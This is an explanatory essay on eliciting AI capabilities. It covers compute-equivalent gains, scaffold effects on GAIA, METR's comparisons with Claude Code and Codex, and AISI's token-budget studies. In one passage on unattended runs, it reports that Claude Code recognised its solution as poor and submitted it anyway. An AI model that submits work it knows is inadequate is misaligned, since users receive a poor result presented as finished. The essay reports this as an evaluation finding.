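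Ten points on one benchmark may be worth more than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It applies to scaffolds, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and anything else that improves a model after its main training. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches some score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need C′ to reach the same score. Then

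CEG = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues used published results, not new experiments, to estimate each enhancement's compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most of the enhancements they examined had a CEG above 5, and some exceeded 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Their main scaffold example was LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible solutions. GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute to train, so the CEG was above 10. Much of that gain may not have needed the tree search, since Kapoor and colleagues later found that calling GPT-4 repeatedly did about as well as the best HumanEval agents.

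The measure is also unstable. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, LATS scored 39 points more than a ReAct agent, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was worth 15. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

CEG = 10^(39/15) ≈ 400

Davidson and colleagues call this figure very uncertain because the line is fitted to only two data points. If tenfold compute had raised the score by only 5 points, the same gain from LATS would give a CEG of about 63 million. A huge CEG can therefore mean that extra training barely raises the benchmark score. The CEG has no meaning when a bare model can't do the task at all because it involves browsing the web or running code. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents instead, but that doesn't express the gap between API-only access and an agent in compute.

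A few months later, METR (2024) measured gains directly on 195 tasks. With a basic scaffold, OpenAI's post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to about 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at each step. The rate rose to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. The results suggest that anyone who can retrain a model has more room to improve it than someone who can only build scaffolds around it, although METR expected that substantial further improvement was possible.

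In a follow-up for the organisation SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast compute-equivalent gains grow, but concluded that the data were insufficient. Other evidence measures gains in percentage points. Starace (below) cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

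### Five models in three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested whether such gaps shrink as models improve. GAIA tests general assistants rather than programming, with questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the hypotheses in advance, predicting that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

Five models attempted 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the middle level, three times each, in three scaffolds:

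- ReAct;
- planner-actor-rater, in which one role plans, one uses the tools, and one reviews the answer and can send it back;
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the middle level. It excludes runs that ended because of a fault in handling errors from Anthropic's web tool.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
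|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The effect of the scaffold depended on the model (p < 0.0001 for the interaction). On the easiest questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as predicted within the Claude family, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On mid-level questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve, and that within the Anthropic family it grows on harder questions.

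The second part of that conclusion is weak. The ReAct agent had a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor, so its deficit combines the effects of the loop and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Starace calls the comparison between them the clean one. In that comparison, however, the scaffolds differ at the middle level by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is close to what the original hypothesis predicted. Gemini's difference of 11 points shows that a leading model can still be sensitive to the scaffold, but the study includes no weaker Gemini model to compare it with.

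The web-tool fault ended 96 of Opus's 516 middle-level runs in the planning scaffolds and none in ReAct. Counting these runs as failures reduces Opus's gap from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out may overstate the planning scaffolds' performance, because the fault may have occurred mostly on questions that needed a lot of web research. Starace also had planned to run the models with reasoning on but ran them with it off to save money. A separate planning step may help much less when a model already reasons before it acts.

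### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR mostly measures time horizons in two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe consults an adviser before every step, generates several possible actions, and has further copies of the model rate them. Sceptics suspected that products such as Claude Code and Codex, which have far more engineering behind them, would produce much longer horizons.

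In February, METR (2026) compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It randomly resampled the results many times to judge the uncertainty. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. METR's earlier, smaller tests with other models also showed no major gains from Claude Code or Codex.

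The test could easily have missed a moderate difference. METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Some of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, but the scaffolds were tested on the same tasks, so a comparison between them is probably more precise than the interval suggests. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result, because quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed the horizon.

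However, the agents ran without human help, and people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. A programmer might have told it to try something else. The test therefore measures how the products perform unattended, which may understate how well they perform in normal use.

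As evidence about the best performance a model can reach with any scaffold, the result shows only that two well-known products did not raise METR's lower bound. Preliminary runs suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using one scaffold for every model would understate the capability of at least one of them. METR now picks a scaffold for each model using a small development set and then measures the time horizon on other tasks, which avoids the upward bias of reporting the best of several noisy scores.

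### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

On one view, scaffolds matter less as models improve. Barbaste and colleagues point to mini-SWE-agent's score of about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, and suggest that success rises with a scaffold's complexity and then flattens out. They call this an untested guiding intuition. METR's comparisons fit this view, and so do most scaffold swaps on coding tasks, where weaker models' scores usually varied more.

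The opposing view is that evaluators keep finding ability that earlier set-ups missed. Its best recent support comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks in one simple scaffold, with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, automatic summaries of earlier steps, and up to 999 submissions. It presents the results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on short hacking tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, which made the past year's trend about 60% steeper.

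In the hacking tests, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. That is realistic for an attacker, who can tell when a break-in works, but less so for a programmer whose bug report comes without a test. More importantly, AISI varied the token budget but kept the scaffold simple. Its results show that a small budget can lead to underestimates of ability, especially for new models. This is compatible with the first view, because a newer model may need fewer scaffold parts and still make good use of far more tokens.

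The two sides can also read the same scores differently, because a gain that shrinks in percentage points as models improve may hold steady or even grow as a share of failures. Cost adds another ambiguity, because a better scaffold might halve the spending needed to reach a fixed score without changing the score at which extra spending stops helping. METR (2026) distinguishes these two measures.

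To show that scaffolds matter less with newer models, an evaluator would have to run several generations of models in a minimal scaffold and in the best of several carefully tuned ones, with equal budgets and on tasks that are still hard for the newest model. If the claim is true, the gap should shrink with each generation, both in points and as a share of failures. Equal scores in two existing scaffolds are weaker evidence, because someone may still build a better scaffold. The evidence would be stronger if another team had seriously tried to beat the minimal scaffold and failed.

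To support the opposing view, a new scaffold would have to beat the best earlier one with the same old, unchanged model snapshot, at the same budget and on tasks without leaks. That would show that the earlier estimate was too low. Showing that estimates are repeatedly too low would take similar results with newer snapshots.

Suitable tasks are running out. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Their update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue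 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models may lack the judgment for such work, or the set-up may have failed to draw it out. Comparing many scaffolds on a task with no automatic check takes a lot of expert time, so elicitation is likely to be weakest where the score depends on human judgment.
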